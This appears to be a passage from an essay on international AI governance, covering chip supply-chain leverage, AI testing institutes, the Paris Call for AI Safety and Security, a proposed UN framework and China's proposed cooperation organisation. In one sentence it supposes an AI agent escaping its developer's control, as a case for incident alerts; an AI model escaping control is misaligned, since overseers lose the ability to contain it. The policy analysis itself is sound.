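A few countries other than the two leading ones control parts of the chip supply chain that neither leader can replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory. Together, their governments could, for example, require every advanced chip to report its location, including chips bound for American data centres. These reports would provide some of the records a treaty would need.

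These countries have mostly used this power alongside Washington. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure. All of these countries depend on the United States for security or technology, so they would find it very hard to impose a condition the American government opposed. In November 2026, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

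Testing institutes need much less power to be useful. Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of them in November 2024. Its members include the United States and Britain but not China. UK AISI has since tested American and Chinese models, and its work with CAISI on Kimi K3 gave defenders a little warning but didn't stop the release. Members of the network could test models from any country in the same way, so this approach doesn't depend on assumptions about which countries' models are dangerous. Its weakness is that a company can refuse to share an unreleased model.

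Singapore has had some success in bringing American and Chinese researchers together. Researchers from institutions in both countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of technical problems that they agreed were worth working on. Rivals can cooperate more easily on some of these problems, such as verifying what a chip is doing, because both would benefit from the answer.

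On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

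The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two governments, the signatories can't bind most of the world's developers by law. Google's absence also matters because Metaculus forecasters consider its parent company the most likely to build AGI first. Still, the alerts could fill a gap in the US-China plan. If OpenAI warns the other signatories that an agent has escaped, Canada and France may find out even if the US government tells only China.

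On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern AI, but neither can inspect a company or stop a training run.

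A global framework would include the countries that a two-power agreement leaves out, which could build dangerous systems or be harmed by them. But nearly 200 governments would be negotiating over systems that most of them don't have, and the United States, which has most of the compute, opposes the idea. According to Stan, it has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections, but governments might agree on a shared definition of a serious incident and a duty to warn any country affected by one.

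In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share AI with poorer countries as well as to agree on rules. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping again called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

Many governments have good reason to be interested in the organisation, since they want access to AI and China publishes models they can run themselves. This offer also helps Chinese companies win users and gives Beijing more influence over standards. The organisation would have little effect on catastrophic risk unless its members agreed on tests that a developer must pass before publishing weights. China could require such tests of its own companies without waiting for the United States, and this would address the part of the danger that comes most clearly from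 China.

Countries that can't influence either government can still limit the damage from a failure. They can repair vulnerable software quickly, pay for disease surveillance and vaccine research, and make sure that hospitals and power companies can keep working without a particular AI model. The last of these matters even without an accident, as when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody in June 2026.
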